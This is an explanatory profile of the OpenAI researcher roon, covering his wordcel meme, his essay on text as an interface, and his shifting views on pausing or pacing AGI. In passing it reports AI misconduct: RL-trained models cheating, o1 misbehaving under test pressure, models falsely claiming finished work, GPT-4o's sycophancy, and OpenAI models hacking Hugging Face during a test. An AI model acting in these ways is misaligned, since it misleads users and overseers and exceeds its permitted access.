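# roon (@tszzl) on AGI, alignment and life inside AI labs

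## The account, its author's public role and his early essays

Roon is the pseudonym of the person who posts on X as @tszzl, with a cartoon avatar. He describes himself publicly as a member of technical staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is one of the "frontier labs", the few companies that train the most capable AI models. People who build AI and people who worry about it have read him widely since about 2022. Most of what he writes is short, and he has deleted some of it. He has also written a few essays and given some long podcast interviews. In 2023 the podcast Infinite Loops billed him as an "AI researcher, memelord extraordinaire, and techno-optimist". A post of his can be a joke and an argument at once, and in *A Song of Shapes and Words* (2022) he wrote that he hated "to make anything explicit that's funnier left unsaid".

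His readers include influential people in technology. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who co-founded Netscape, took up roon's vocabulary in February 2022. In the same week Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sent confused followers to roon's explanation of it. Know Your Meme's *Wordcel / Shape Rotator / Mathcel*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, records that one of his posts from December 2021 drew over 1,900 likes in a little more than a month, and another from 3 February 2022 drew over 1,600 in ten hours. Interviewers have also asked him about AI. The Cognitive Revolution's *roon's Heroic Duty*, a rebroadcast of his appearance on the show Doom Debates, has segments on his estimate of the chance of catastrophe, on regulation and on whether to pause AI development.

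Following those conversations requires knowing a few terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly everything. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend, or what is good, which can differ because people sometimes intend bad things. "Doomer" is a loose and often hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to destroy or disempower humanity. E/acc, short for effective accelerationism, is an opposing movement whose members want to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible.

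### Shape rotators and wordcels

Roon first became widely known for a joke about intelligence tests. In a mental rotation task, a person looks at a drawing of a solid figure, usually made of cubes, and picks out which other drawings show the same figure from a new angle. The wrong answers look similar but don't match the figure at any angle. Steven Vandenberg and Allan Kuse published a version in 1978 that researchers have since used in hundreds of studies. Scores reflect more than mental imagery. Mather and Condon (2023) note in *Development of a Public-Domain Measure of Two-Dimensional Rotation Ability* that some people turn the whole figure in their heads, while others turn it part by part or reason their way to the answer.

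Through early 2021, by roon's account, people in his part of Twitter were arguing about IQ tests, and many refused to believe that skill at mentally rotating boxes indicated any other ability. For fun, he argued that it did. On 17 October 2021 he posted that Logo Daedalus, a pseudonymous writer on history and philosophy, "has never rotated a shape in his life and it shows". Logo Daedalus replied by attacking machine learning as a fraudulent field, and roon called him "an extreme wordcel". The suffix comes from "incel", short for involuntary celibate. A wordcel is someone with a gift for words who feels the world hasn't rewarded it, or whose gift gets in the way of doing anything practical.

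Roon believed he had coined the word in that quarrel, according to his essay quoted in VICE's *OK, WTF Are Wordcels and Shape Rotators?* Know Your Meme found two uses on the message board 4chan in 2019 and could not tell whether he had seen them, but he certainly made the word popular. In December 2021 he used it to sort whole industries. He assigned deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies modern AI, to the rotators, saying it offended people who like theory but "empirically works to produce absurd miracles". He assigned cryptocurrency to the wordcels and called it "mostly scams". The investor Balaji Srinivasan posted a translation the next day and added that the two-way split was a lossy approximation to a space with four clusters. This is a strong criticism, since two abilities give four combinations of high and low.

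The terms spread beyond roon's circle on 2 February 2022. Andreessen asked why wordcels win fights with shape rotators, and answered that rotators spend a tenth of their time on words while wordcels spend all of it. Taylor Lorenz, then a columnist at the Washington Post, shared a screenshot of an Andreessen post with her followers, which VICE credits with bringing the joke to a general audience. By the next day the psychologist Jordan Peterson was using "wordcel" as a synonym for "woke". Roon disavowed this, called Peterson "a king wordcel", and published *A Song of Shapes and Words* the same day. He doubted that he could still control what the words meant, and said they had spread because people "are starved for good dichotomies and consumable sources of identity".

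The essay starts from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. The forum post *“Wordcel” vs. “Shape Rotator”* reprints a passage in which roon wrote that analysing many people's scores on a battery of cognitive tests yields two main axes, one visuospatial and one verbal. He granted that the two correlate positively. He then wrote that rotators prefer things to people and stay in contact with the tangible world, while wordcels get lost in abstractions, and that engineers were gaining power while journalists were losing it.

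The concession about correlation weakens the meme more than roon let on. If the two types were really opposed, people who were better with words would tend to be worse with shapes, but psychologists find a positive correlation. Malanchini, Rimfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for a unitary structure of spatial cognition beyond general intelligence*, cite the observation that almost all cognitive tests correlate moderately and positively. Psychologists call what the tests share *g*, for general intelligence. Suppose the correlation between spatial and verbal scores is 0.3 and both follow the usual bell curve. Then about 60 people in 100 fall on the same side of average on both, and only 40 are lopsided in the way the meme describes.

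A trade-off can still show up inside a selected group. If a company hires on the sum of the two abilities, then among the people who barely got in, those weaker at shapes must be stronger at words. This may partly explain why the types felt so familiar to people in technology, though this is conjecture.

Research supports some of the meme. In a sample of 2,660 twins, Malanchini and colleagues found that genetic differences accounted for 84% of the variation in a general factor of spatial ability. They also found that 45% of this heritability was independent of *g*, so spatial ability is partly distinct from general intelligence. *Why do spatial abilities predict mathematical performance?* puts the correlation between the two at about 0.5 and cites work in which spatial ability at 13 predicted the later choice of a technical degree. The line about things and people has support too. Mather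 and Condon report that spatially talented people often prefer "realistic" and "investigative" work to "social" work, and roon describes the rotator in nearly the same words.

The sorting of actual people is the weaker part. Roon allowed that the heads of the big technology companies are verbally gifted, yet put them with the rotators "by affinity and by practice". He put cryptocurrency enthusiasts with the wordcels, although their field rests on mathematics. If affinity can override ability, no test score could count against the sorting, and the psychometrics no longer supports it. The sorting then reflects only a preference for people whose ideas have been tested in practice, which recurs in his writing about AI. It is hard to know how much of the rest he meant, since he wrote in the same essay, about the IQ dispute behind the joke, that he would "weaponize any emotionally charged discourse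 for satire and engagement".

Munger took the class conflict in it seriously in *Sympathy for the Wordcel*. He counted himself among the people who believe that if you write the right words and enough others read them, democracy will make the world better. He thought "wordcel" was an undignified name for a real loss, the declining power of writing and deliberation over institutions that now run on software. In politics, he thought "shape rotation" could mean either translating the old values into institutions suited to the internet, which he welcomed, or permanent disruption at a speed that leaves no room for contemplation or raising children. He wasn't sure the technologists knew which they wanted.

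roon is still associated with the joke. In November 2023 he went on Infinite Loops to discuss how he came up with it, as well as a series of imagined outcomes for the world after AGI, which are also the subject of his essay "AGI Futures". The host brought the episode back in September 2025 as one of his favourites and described it the same way (Infinite Loops, 2025).

### Text as a universal interface

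Seven months after his essay on wordcels, roon argued in *Text Is the Universal Interface* (2022) that written language was about to become the way people operate computers. The essay appeared on 8 September 2022 as a guest post for Scale, a company that supplies data to AI developers. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November. The best-known language model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-3, which programmers used by sending it text over the internet and paying by the length of that text. Suhail Doshi, a software entrepreneur, and Tiago Forte, who writes about note-taking, recommended roon's essay within three days.

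The title comes from Douglas McIlroy, one of the people behind Unix, an operating system from around 1970 whose descendants run most of the world's servers. McIlroy wanted programmers to write small programs that do one thing well, that work together, and that handle streams of text, "because that is a universal interface". Roon's argument from there runs roughly as follows:

1. Unix programs combine easily because they all read text and write text, so the output of any one can become the input of any other.
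2. A large language model also reads text and writes text.
3. A prompt, the instruction placed in front of the input, settles what the model does with that input, so each new prompt amounts to a new program.
4. Programs made out of prompts therefore combine as Unix programs do.
5. People can write down a great many tasks as text in and text out, including tasks that do not look like language.
6. So a language model can serve as a general tool for those tasks.

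A prompt can be seen as a program because it changes what the model computes. A language model assigns a probability P(*y* | *x*) to each possible continuation *y* of the text *x* that it has received. With a fixed prompt *p* in front of *x*, the model computes P(*y* | *p*, *x*) instead, so changing *p* leads to different output for the same *x*. Roon called each such setting a "mood", and noted that GPT-3 seemed to become more cogent when the prompt introduced it as an extremely intelligent AI. To show how many kinds of task fit into text, he pointed to chess, which models had picked up from game records on the web, and to a robot whose builders used a language model to approve or reject its possible next moves, such as finding a sponge before washing the dishes.

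His main example was Mem, a note-taking app. If a user with three hundred notes searches for "office lease", the app sends GPT-3 a separate prompt for each note, containing an instruction to summarise, a few sample notes with good summaries, and the note itself. A second prompt contains all the summaries, the words "office lease" and an instruction to rank the summaries by relevance. The app then shows the notes in the order GPT-3 returns. Unix programmers call this a pipe, because the output of one step becomes the input of the next. Mem did not have to train a model, which would have required a large collection of users' notes that a young company does not have. To make the prompts cheaper, an engineer shortens one, runs it on perhaps twenty difficult notes, and keeps the change if the summaries are no worse.

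The claim that prompts combine as Unix programs do is the step most open to attack. Recto (2025), in *Text is Not the Universal Interface*, objected that roon had conflated two senses of "text". The first is a data format, a sequence of characters that people can read and programs can process without agreeing on anything more elaborate. The list of file names that a Unix program prints is text in this sense, and Recto accepted that it could be called universal. The second is free-form natural language. Anything that accepts natural language also accepts the data format, but many programs that accept the format cannot take natural language, and almost nothing in computing before language models could. The record of Unix is therefore evidence about text as a format and does not support the idea that one can state any problem in English and get it solved.

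McIlroy also told programmers not to clutter their output with extraneous information, because another program would have to read it. A model that opens its list with a friendly sentence breaks that rule, and the next program in the chain may fail. Recto borrowed a complaint from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who in 1984 warned against tools with "an interface too fuzzy to be precise in". Because such an interface accepts any request, users come to expect an answer to any request, and models will produce a wrong one without any sign that it is wrong. Recto added that a single giant model that attempts everything breaks the first Unix rule, to do one thing well.

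Roon has a partial answer to the last point. He treated the model and its prompt together as the unit, and a prompt that only summarises notes does do one thing. Natural language is less precise than code, but he also noticed an advantage that Recto doesn't mention. Programs made of prompts can recover from a user's mistakes, whereas an ordinary Unix program stops or does something unintended. Neither point shows that a model can do a task just because people can write it down. That depends on how good the model is, which roon partly acknowledged when he wrote that, with a smart enough model and a good enough prompt, the approach "may be true of every business challenge".

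Models have since become much better, so Recto's list of defects, such as invented functions and projects too large for the model to take in, describes the spring of 2025 better than the end of 2026. His distinction still helps explain how AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software, work. Haldar argues that the most successful agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, run in a Unix environment because it gives them small, old tools to combine and passes everything between those tools as text. Rieck, in *LLMs Are Proof That Unix Won*, describes the model as a translator between natural language and Unix commands, while granting that language models are neither small nor confined to one task. This arrangement uses both of Recto's senses, since the person writes loose English and the model turns it into exact commands that ordinary programs carry out. Roon had pictured the prompted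 models as the programs in the pipe. They now mostly act as the user who types the commands, though agents that hand out work to subagents come closer to his picture. A thread in *Andy Arditi's Shortform* includes a report of Claude Opus 4.6 quoting McIlroy's line about text streams to its subagents, unprompted.

Roon named photographs, video and graphical interfaces as things text would not cover, but he expected people to command those through text as well. He cited Adept, a start-up that wanted a typed request to set off the right actions in Excel or Word. Labs did build agents that work this way. They take a screenshot, decide where to click, and take another screenshot. The user's request is still text, but the agent has to read a picture, so text is the interface only on the user's side. Arditi thinks this wastes language models' strengths and that the command line suits them better.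 Roon's prediction looks good for software with a command line, but a lot of software was built only for people using a mouse, and agents have had to learn to look at the screen to use it.

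## Can anyone slow AGI? From inevitability to pacing

In early 2024 roon told his followers on X to stop worrying about when AGI would arrive. He wrote, "Pretty much nothing needs to change course", and said they would do better to worry about their parents and their marriages, since timelines were outside their control. He added that he, half his colleagues and "Sama" (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive) "could drop dead and AGI would still happen", and that if he felt no control, everyone else certainly shouldn't. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the posts and replies in his newsletter, thezvi, which is useful because roon deleted at least one of them. Roon said he deletes posts when he thinks people are likely to misunderstand them, and that he wouldn't post secrets in the first place.

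His argument was roughly this:

1. AI development is on course for AGI, and nothing about it has to change for AGI to arrive.
2. No individual can alter that course, even inside OpenAI.
3. Worry about something one cannot control is idle.
4. So people should stop worrying about AGI and attend to their own lives.

This works for a person who really can do nothing, but not for people acting together, who can decide an outcome that none of them controls alone, as voters do in an election. Roon went from "no individual controls this" to something close to "nobody can do anything", and most of his critics objected to that step in some form.

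Roon's line about half his colleagues may have meant that OpenAI's staff are replaceable, so a competitor would build AGI if they vanished. It may also have meant that OpenAI was already so close that the remaining half would build it. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post preferred the second reading because of the word "half". The difference matters for slowing AGI, because a government can delay it by restraining OpenAI if no other lab is close, but if several are, that mostly changes who gets there first.

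Simeon, replying on X, thought fewer than 200 irreplaceable people worked at the frontier. He put OpenAI's lead at more than a year and argued that any one of those people could affect the timeline. Roon had claimed only that AGI would happen, not that its date was fixed, so both could be right. OpenAI has also since lost its lead. *roon (@tszzl)*, an online analysis of posts collected in May 2026, reports that roon wrote in April 2026 that the knowledge to build AI "is diffuse" and that several firms compete at the frontier. This makes each researcher easier to replace than Simeon supposed.

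PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, replied that AGI "requires hordes of engineers with million dollar paychecks" and an unrestricted supply of very complex hardware. Roon had described what would happen if everyone carried on, but a government with power over chips or data centres could interrupt development. So AGI was not strictly inevitable, though this doesn't show that any government would act.

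Tolga Bilge conceded the most to roon. He broadly agreed that OpenAI could not control the pace, because if it paused, a less responsible company would take its place and the money would follow. He argued that governments therefore had to step in and solve the coordination problem. On this view, individuals are powerless to set the pace themselves, but they can ask governments to intervene. In 2026, roon signed a statement that makes nearly the same request.

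Mowshowitz accepted roon's advice for most people, who are not trying to influence AI, but objected to extending it to everyone. Roon then retreated to the narrower version. He told Connor Leahy, who founded the AI safety company Conjecture, that Leahy was "obviously not powerless" and should do what he could for his cause. Roon explained that most people have no insight into whether AGI will cause ruin, and that constant dread does them no good. This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that if he felt no control, everyone else certainly shouldn't feel any. Roon also said he had taken worries about deployment to OpenAI's leadership, which makes little sense if he thinks nobody there has any influence.

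### Duty and surrendered agency

Leahy had thanked roon for his bluntness and then accused him of giving up his agency. Leahy argued that San Francisco's technologists talk like lone heroes but look for a higher power to submit to, because submission relieves them of responsibility. He called e/acc the most cartoonish example. Roon answered that he was not e/acc and was "repelled by the idea of letting the strongest replicator win". He described his own creed as simple and ancient: "find your duty and do it without fretting about the outcome".

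Leahy's next post had seven parts, much of it an allegory about shamans and spirits, and drew about 450,000 views. Roon reposted it with the comment "He kinda cooked my ass." In the post, Leahy argued that relief from anxiety cannot justify a belief, because feeling better about the world does not make the world better. He also argued that an appeal to duty cannot settle whether to build AGI, because duty can justify anything, depending on which duty a person picks.

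Christian Keil, another participant, pointed out that Leahy had explained why roon's worldview would be bad if it were wrong, but had never shown that it was wrong. Leahy agreed. He said that in that post he had criticized the way roon reasoned and had not tried to refute roon's claims about AI.

On 7 March roon returned to the subject of duty. He argued that people who start a company or choose a partner weigh the alternatives first and then stop weighing them every day, because action fails if it constantly needs new evidence. He gave two examples. Arjuna, the warrior in the Hindu scripture the Bhagavad Gita, hesitates before a battle against his own kin, and the god Krishna tells him to fight. J. Robert Oppenheimer, roon said, had to build the atomic bomb despite the risks and would have ceded it to the Germans if he had been indecisive.

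Mowshowitz agreed that nobody can reargue a commitment every day, but he thought people should reopen one when circumstances change or strong new information arrives. He thought some commitments need this much more than others, with marriage near the low end and building AGI at the high end. The Oppenheimer example helps his case more than roon's. As Mowshowitz pointed out, Germany never got close to a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat kept checking whether his reason for working on the American project still held, and he left in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had abandoned their own.

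Roon later softened his position. In the Doom Debates interview that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast in late 2024, he said he no longer endorsed everything in the thread and that his concession to Leahy had been partly theatrical. He now described duty as a way to keep working under uncertainty, since researchers cannot know in advance which project will succeed and those who worry about it all day do worse work. That seems right about predicting success, but Leahy had been asking whether a project should succeed.

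### The Doom Debates conversation

Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, believes that AI is likely to end in catastrophe and supports a pause. He asked roon for his "p(doom)", the probability of doom, which Shapira defined as the loss of most of the value in human life today. Roon did not want to name a number. When pressed, he said his was definitely below 10%, and then that it was probably below 1% but not zero.

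Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, introduced this as an estimate of human extinction, but roon had been asked a slightly different question. Roon also said that he had left out other outcomes that worried him, such as a military dictatorship that runs on AI, or one group of AIs whose values dominate for a very long time. He said he would "obviously" sign the well-known statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. He thought it was incoherent to expect AI to change everything and pose no existential risk. He belonged to neither camp, though he sided with the optimists on whether to keep building.

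Labenz attributed roon's optimism to three beliefs: that models absorb human values from their training text, that competing AIs will restrain one another, and that "the good guys" will build powerful AI first.

On values, roon argued that a model picks up human character from what people have written, and that later training on people's ratings mostly draws this character out. He expected the alignment methods that work on very intelligent models to extend current ones. Shapira thought the tests mattered more than the character, because developers select models for high scores and a capable model will do whatever raises its score. He added that a model running a company would face situations unlike any test. Roon conceded that enough optimisation pressure on a task, without guardrails, would misalign a model. He also said that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them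 for succeeding at tasks, seemed more alive than chatbots because they tried so hard, and that they sometimes cheated.

He took comfort from tests of OpenAI's o1, in which the model misbehaved only 1% or 2% of the time when evaluators pushed it to. The rate should be lower in ordinary work, which is less provocative than those tests, but even a low rate is less comforting for an agent that works through many tasks. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of tasks, independently each time, the chance of at least one lapse in 100 tasks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

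Roon compared competing AIs to trading firms, which will do almost anything for money but operate among rivals, an exchange and regulators. He did not promise that these forces would balance out. In his account of the good guys, friendly superintelligences would repair software flaws before terrorists could exploit them, though he admitted that the plan was delicate and required great skill at every step. Labenz distrusted any analysis that starts by sorting people into good and bad, because people seldom question that sorting when they most need to. Shapira asked how a plan that delicate could have a 99% chance of working. Roon replied that his number excluded bad outcomes short of total loss, which only partly answers the question.

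Their argument about nuclear weapons shows that roon's confidence came from trusting institutions to correct their course. Shapira suggested that the yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe might have been 1% or 2%. At 1%, the chance of getting through 70 years is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%, and at 2% it is about 24%. Roon wondered whether ten or twenty "near misses" could all have been near, given that none ended in war, and he credited the governments and officers who chose not to fire. But survivors will always find that their institutions coped, so the record supports this trust less than it seems to. Roon said he needed to think more about it.

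He rejected a pause as unwise and impossible, saying "it's too late" even if PauseAI had total influence over Bay Area companies. But he supported international monitoring, public testing of what models can do, and perhaps agreements never to build certain weapons with AI. He thought no international law was strong enough to stop AI progress worldwide, unless "some massively bad event" made people willing to consider it.

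Roon also expected Meta to stop releasing the weights of its models, the learned numbers that let anyone run and modify them. He thought immediate release would be "pretty irresponsible" above some level of capability, but he did not think that releasing Meta's next model would guarantee doom, since turning it into a weapons designer would probably take a lot of computing power. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia's chief executive and many companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter in favour of open weights, and roon attacked the campaign around it. Mowshowitz quotes him in *AI #179 Part 2* calling it "sickening" that billionaires were telling dissenters to "read the room". Roon's complaint was about the pressure tactics, so it is little evidence of whether his view of the models had changed.

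### From "squandered" to "we must pace the frontier"

According to *roon (@tszzl)*, roon wrote as late as 20 April 2026 that a pause "would be entirely squandered", because people who run complex systems deal with problems as they come up. Two days later he reportedly added that those who panic about catastrophe help make it unlikely. The two posts are in some tension, because panic can only prevent a catastrophe by getting someone to change what they are doing, and a pause is one such change.

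In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models, including an unreleased research prototype, hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander wrote that roon seemed "spooked". Roon and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, argued about what to do, and roon doubted that one lab slowing down would help. Alexander agreed with roon, guessing that removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10%, since its researchers and computing power would go to its competitors.

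In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Irving's view that nobody at a frontier lab could rationally do capabilities research at that point. Irving denied that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma, where each lab does better by continuing, whatever the others do. They would be in one only if a lab gained more from continuing than it lost from the added risk of disaster. If the risk is high enough, it is rational for a lab to stop alone, and doing so makes it easier for the others to stop. Irving acknowledged that this depends on how dangerous the situation is, so someone with roon's 2024 estimate of the risk could accept his logic and still continue.

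Alexander also discusses the post that comes closest to explaining roon's shift. In 2023 some people had argued for saving a pause until near the end, when AI would be good enough to help with alignment research and even six months would achieve a lot. Roon thought this argument had aged well. It suggests a way to reconcile his posts, since a pause would achieve little until researchers had capable AI to help them. But the reason he reportedly gave in April was about complex systems in general, and better AI doesn't weaken it, so he seems to have changed his mind at least in part.

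On 28 July employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

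Roon signed the open letter. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the day of publication includes "Roon — Member of Technical Staff, OpenAI", then one of 330 signatories from the company. Roon said he had signed with his real name and the organisers "decided it's cooler if I'm roon" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

A pause stops frontier development for a time, while pacing lets it continue at a deliberately limited speed. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off. Samuel Hammond expected that once AI automates AI research, a jump in capability that used to take three to six months could come every day. Dean Ball of OpenAI, another signatory, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than the current one.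 Mowshowitz quotes all three.

Even this would take a lot of work to set up. Alexander reprints a reading of the statement by Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, who saw two coordination problems. The first is among American companies, and the US government could solve it by regulating them. The second is between the United States and China, and solving it would require talks, a treaty, and technology to check, for instance, that neither side was secretly training a model above an agreed size.

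Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the signatories had understated the danger. He said experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that the authorities would immediately close a bridge with odds like those. Mowshowitz defended the vagueness because it let people with different beliefs sign. For the same reason, one cannot tell from roon's signature whether he still puts the chance of total loss below 1%.

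He sounded gloomier in August. The planet goes through a machine intelligence singularity only once, he wrote, and it was "pretty weird" to be living through it, which "bodes poorly in some ways". He mentioned anthropic arguments, which treat one's existence at a particular time and place as evidence. He probably meant roughly that if humanity had a vast future ahead, most people who ever live would live after the singularity, so living right beside it is some evidence that the future is short. Many philosophers reject this reasoning, and roon attached no number to it.

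Altman said OpenAI had paused training after the Hugging Face incident, and Semafor later described the company as slowing its frontier work over safety concerns. This counts against the idea that nobody at OpenAI has any control over its pace. But it doesn't show that the field as a whole slowed, and roon's doubts about acting alone were about the whole field.

By late October his profile on X read "we must pace the frontier". This goes further than the statement he signed, which calls for the means to slow down but leaves open whether to use them. Much of his earlier view is unchanged. He had never thought that one person or one lab could decide the outcome, and he already favoured international monitoring in 2024. But he dropped the belief that it was too late for collective action to change the speed of development. In 2024 he had made an exception for a massively bad event. The Hugging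 Face hack may have been that event for him, but this is an inference, as he did not give it as a reason.

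## Model character, alignment and human control

Roon's view of pacing changed, but he continued to believe that making AI capable and making it behave well are not rival projects. In early 2024 he posted that anyone who accepts "the capabilities vs alignment framing" becomes "mind killed", as thezvi records. "Mind killed" is slang from internet rationality forums for someone who has picked a side and stopped thinking. He was attacking the idea that every researcher works either on capabilities, which brings danger closer, or on alignment, which holds it off.

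Actual research is harder to classify as either alignment or capabilities work. Researchers proposed training models on people's ratings of their answers as a way to align them, but this also made the models far more useful. Mowshowitz agreed that nearly all alignment work probably advances capabilities and that much capabilities work helps with alignment, but he replied that people should still ask which of the two a project advances more. One project might make models much more capable and slightly easier to control, while another might make them slightly more capable and much easier to control. It matters a lot which project gets done first.

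According to *roon (@tszzl) — Persona Analysis*, Roon went further on 20 April 2026, writing that capabilities and alignment had never been orthogonal goals and that organisations good at one are good at the other. He also told readers to reject the "strong orthogonality thesis", according to *@tszzl (roon)*, a similar online profile.

The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Because this is a claim about which minds are possible, a pattern among companies can't refute it. Stronger versions of the thesis make claims about which minds are likely or easy to build. Roon's observation is only weak evidence about those versions, because there are few frontier labs to compare, and because money and talented staff could make a lab good at both kinds of work without either one helping the other.

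Roon's own employer is an awkward example. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a post from 2026, identifies at least three high-profile failures in how OpenAI trained its models to behave. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the same month as roon's post, describes capable models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Roon could answer that a coding agent that lies about finishing is also a worse product, so the labs have good reason to fix it. But that depends on customers noticing the lie, and they are less able to check the work on harder tasks. Even a lab that leads in capabilities can decide that its alignment work needs to catch up. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI announced in a statement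 quoted by thezvi that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

### GPT-4o as a test case

The best-known of OpenAI's failures involved GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made the model sycophantic: it flattered users or agreed with them even when this was untrue or against their interests. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said in a statement, reprinted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

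OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, an explanation that Willison (2025), in *30th April 2025*, called "relatively thin". Mowshowitz's *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* recounts the company's second, more specific explanation, that it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. As a simplification, suppose training pushes a model to maximise *r* + λ*t*, where *r* is its score on the older reward signals, *t* is its score from the buttons, and λ is the weight on the buttons. If a more flattering answer lowers *r* by Δ*r* and raises *t* by Δ*t*, training favours it whenever λΔ*t* is greater than Δ*r*. The model can therefore learn to flatter people without anyone at the company wanting it to.

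Before a release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and has experts spend time talking to the model, a step OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* calls "vibe checks". None of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, so the April version was misaligned by the company's own standard. Training on users' ratings had made this version worse, although a similar method had made earlier models more helpful.

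OpenAI then retired GPT-4o twice. It first removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users objected so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within about two days. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a series of apologies and "a strategic retreat". On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently retire the model on 13 February. According to users, Altman had promised plenty of notice before any retirement and had said in October that none was planned.

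On 6 November 2025, roon posted, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". The wording and date come from the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), which is hardly neutral, as it accuses him of cruelty to a user in distress. But The Decoder, an AI news site, also reported that month that an unnamed OpenAI developer had called GPT-4o "misaligned". On 8 February 2026, five days before the model's final shutdown, roon posted a parody of the Sermon on the Mount in which a heckler begs to keep 4o. When a peer warned him about stirring up a hornets' nest, he replied that he loved kicking it.

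Many of the people he was mocking had practical complaints. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of emotional attachment in 27% of 1,482 posts from the protest. Other users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it, and one called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Many resented losing the choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) looked at roughly 57,000 posts and put 15% under experiences with the model and about the same share under OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it.

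Others felt a more personal loss. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared the old model to a friend and reported crying all morning. The movement argues that GPT-4o helped disabled and neurodivergent people cope with daily life. In its survey of 604 users, 75% said the model had increased their human connections and only 1% reported worse social lives. The survey probably reached mostly people who still loved the model, so it is weak evidence of how often the model did harm, but it is evidence that some people felt they had lost an aid they relied on. OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o. The movement called that figure manufactured, because most of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users had no access to the model. Even if the figure is right, 0.1% of 800 million users is about 800,000 people.

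Opponents treat the attachment as a symptom. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence its users until they fight its retirement. This is plausible, since a model trained partly on approval will tend to win approval. But by this argument, every protest counts as evidence against the model, and the same reasoning would discredit people who admire a good teacher. What happened to the model's users would be better evidence. Reports have linked GPT-4o to suicides and delusions. A former family therapist who relied on the model feared that shutting it down could also lead to suicides. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* concludes that OpenAI could not run such a model safely, and that removing it might destabilise the people most attached to it.

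Roon's description of GPT-4o holds up better than his treatment of its users. The April failure supports his claim that the model was "insufficiently aligned", although OpenAI had already rolled that version back by the time he posted. He did not address how a company should retire something that people depend on. The dispute also exposes a gap in the idea of alignment, because whether a model is aligned depends partly on who decides what is good for its users. GPT-4o did what many users wanted, but OpenAI had come to think that some of what they wanted was bad for them.

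### Claude as a someone, GPT as a tool

Roon turned to who shapes whom in a thread about Anthropic on 3 May 2026, which Mowshowitz preserved in *What is Anthropic?*. He described Anthropic as an organisation that "loves and worships claude" and "is run in significant part by claude". He thought this was partly true of OpenAI and other labs as well, but strongest there. He guessed that Claude would come to help screen job applicants for cultural fit and write performance reviews. That would create a loop:

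1. Anthropic's staff train Claude and shape its character.
2. Claude helps to decide who joins the staff and who does well there.
3. Those people train the next Claude.

If Claude's values were slightly off, the loop could make the error worse, because the people most likely to notice it would be less likely to get hired.

He thought GPT was different, apart from GPT-4o, because people treat it as a tool, like a car or a hand axe, and don't expect to meet anyone there. A friend told him she asked GPT her embarrassing questions because she didn't want to ask Claude. "There is no Other so there is no Judgement", he wrote. He thought people nonetheless crave guidance from a moral superior. He called the thread "a cautionary post" about a single point of failure and wanted "the human pantheon rather than machine god".

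Two Anthropic employees objected to the word "worship". Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, said that what roon was seeing was closer to concern about how traits generalise in an AI, particularly the trait of seeing itself as a tool. A colleague who posts as jeremy explained that Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives reasons for its principles so that Claude can act sensibly in cases no rule anticipated. He added that Anthropic can't treat Claude as capable of moral reasoning and also rule out its objecting to instructions, even Anthropic's own. He didn't think this made Claude the final judge of what is good, and pointed out that monasteries don't "staff a department to catch god lying".

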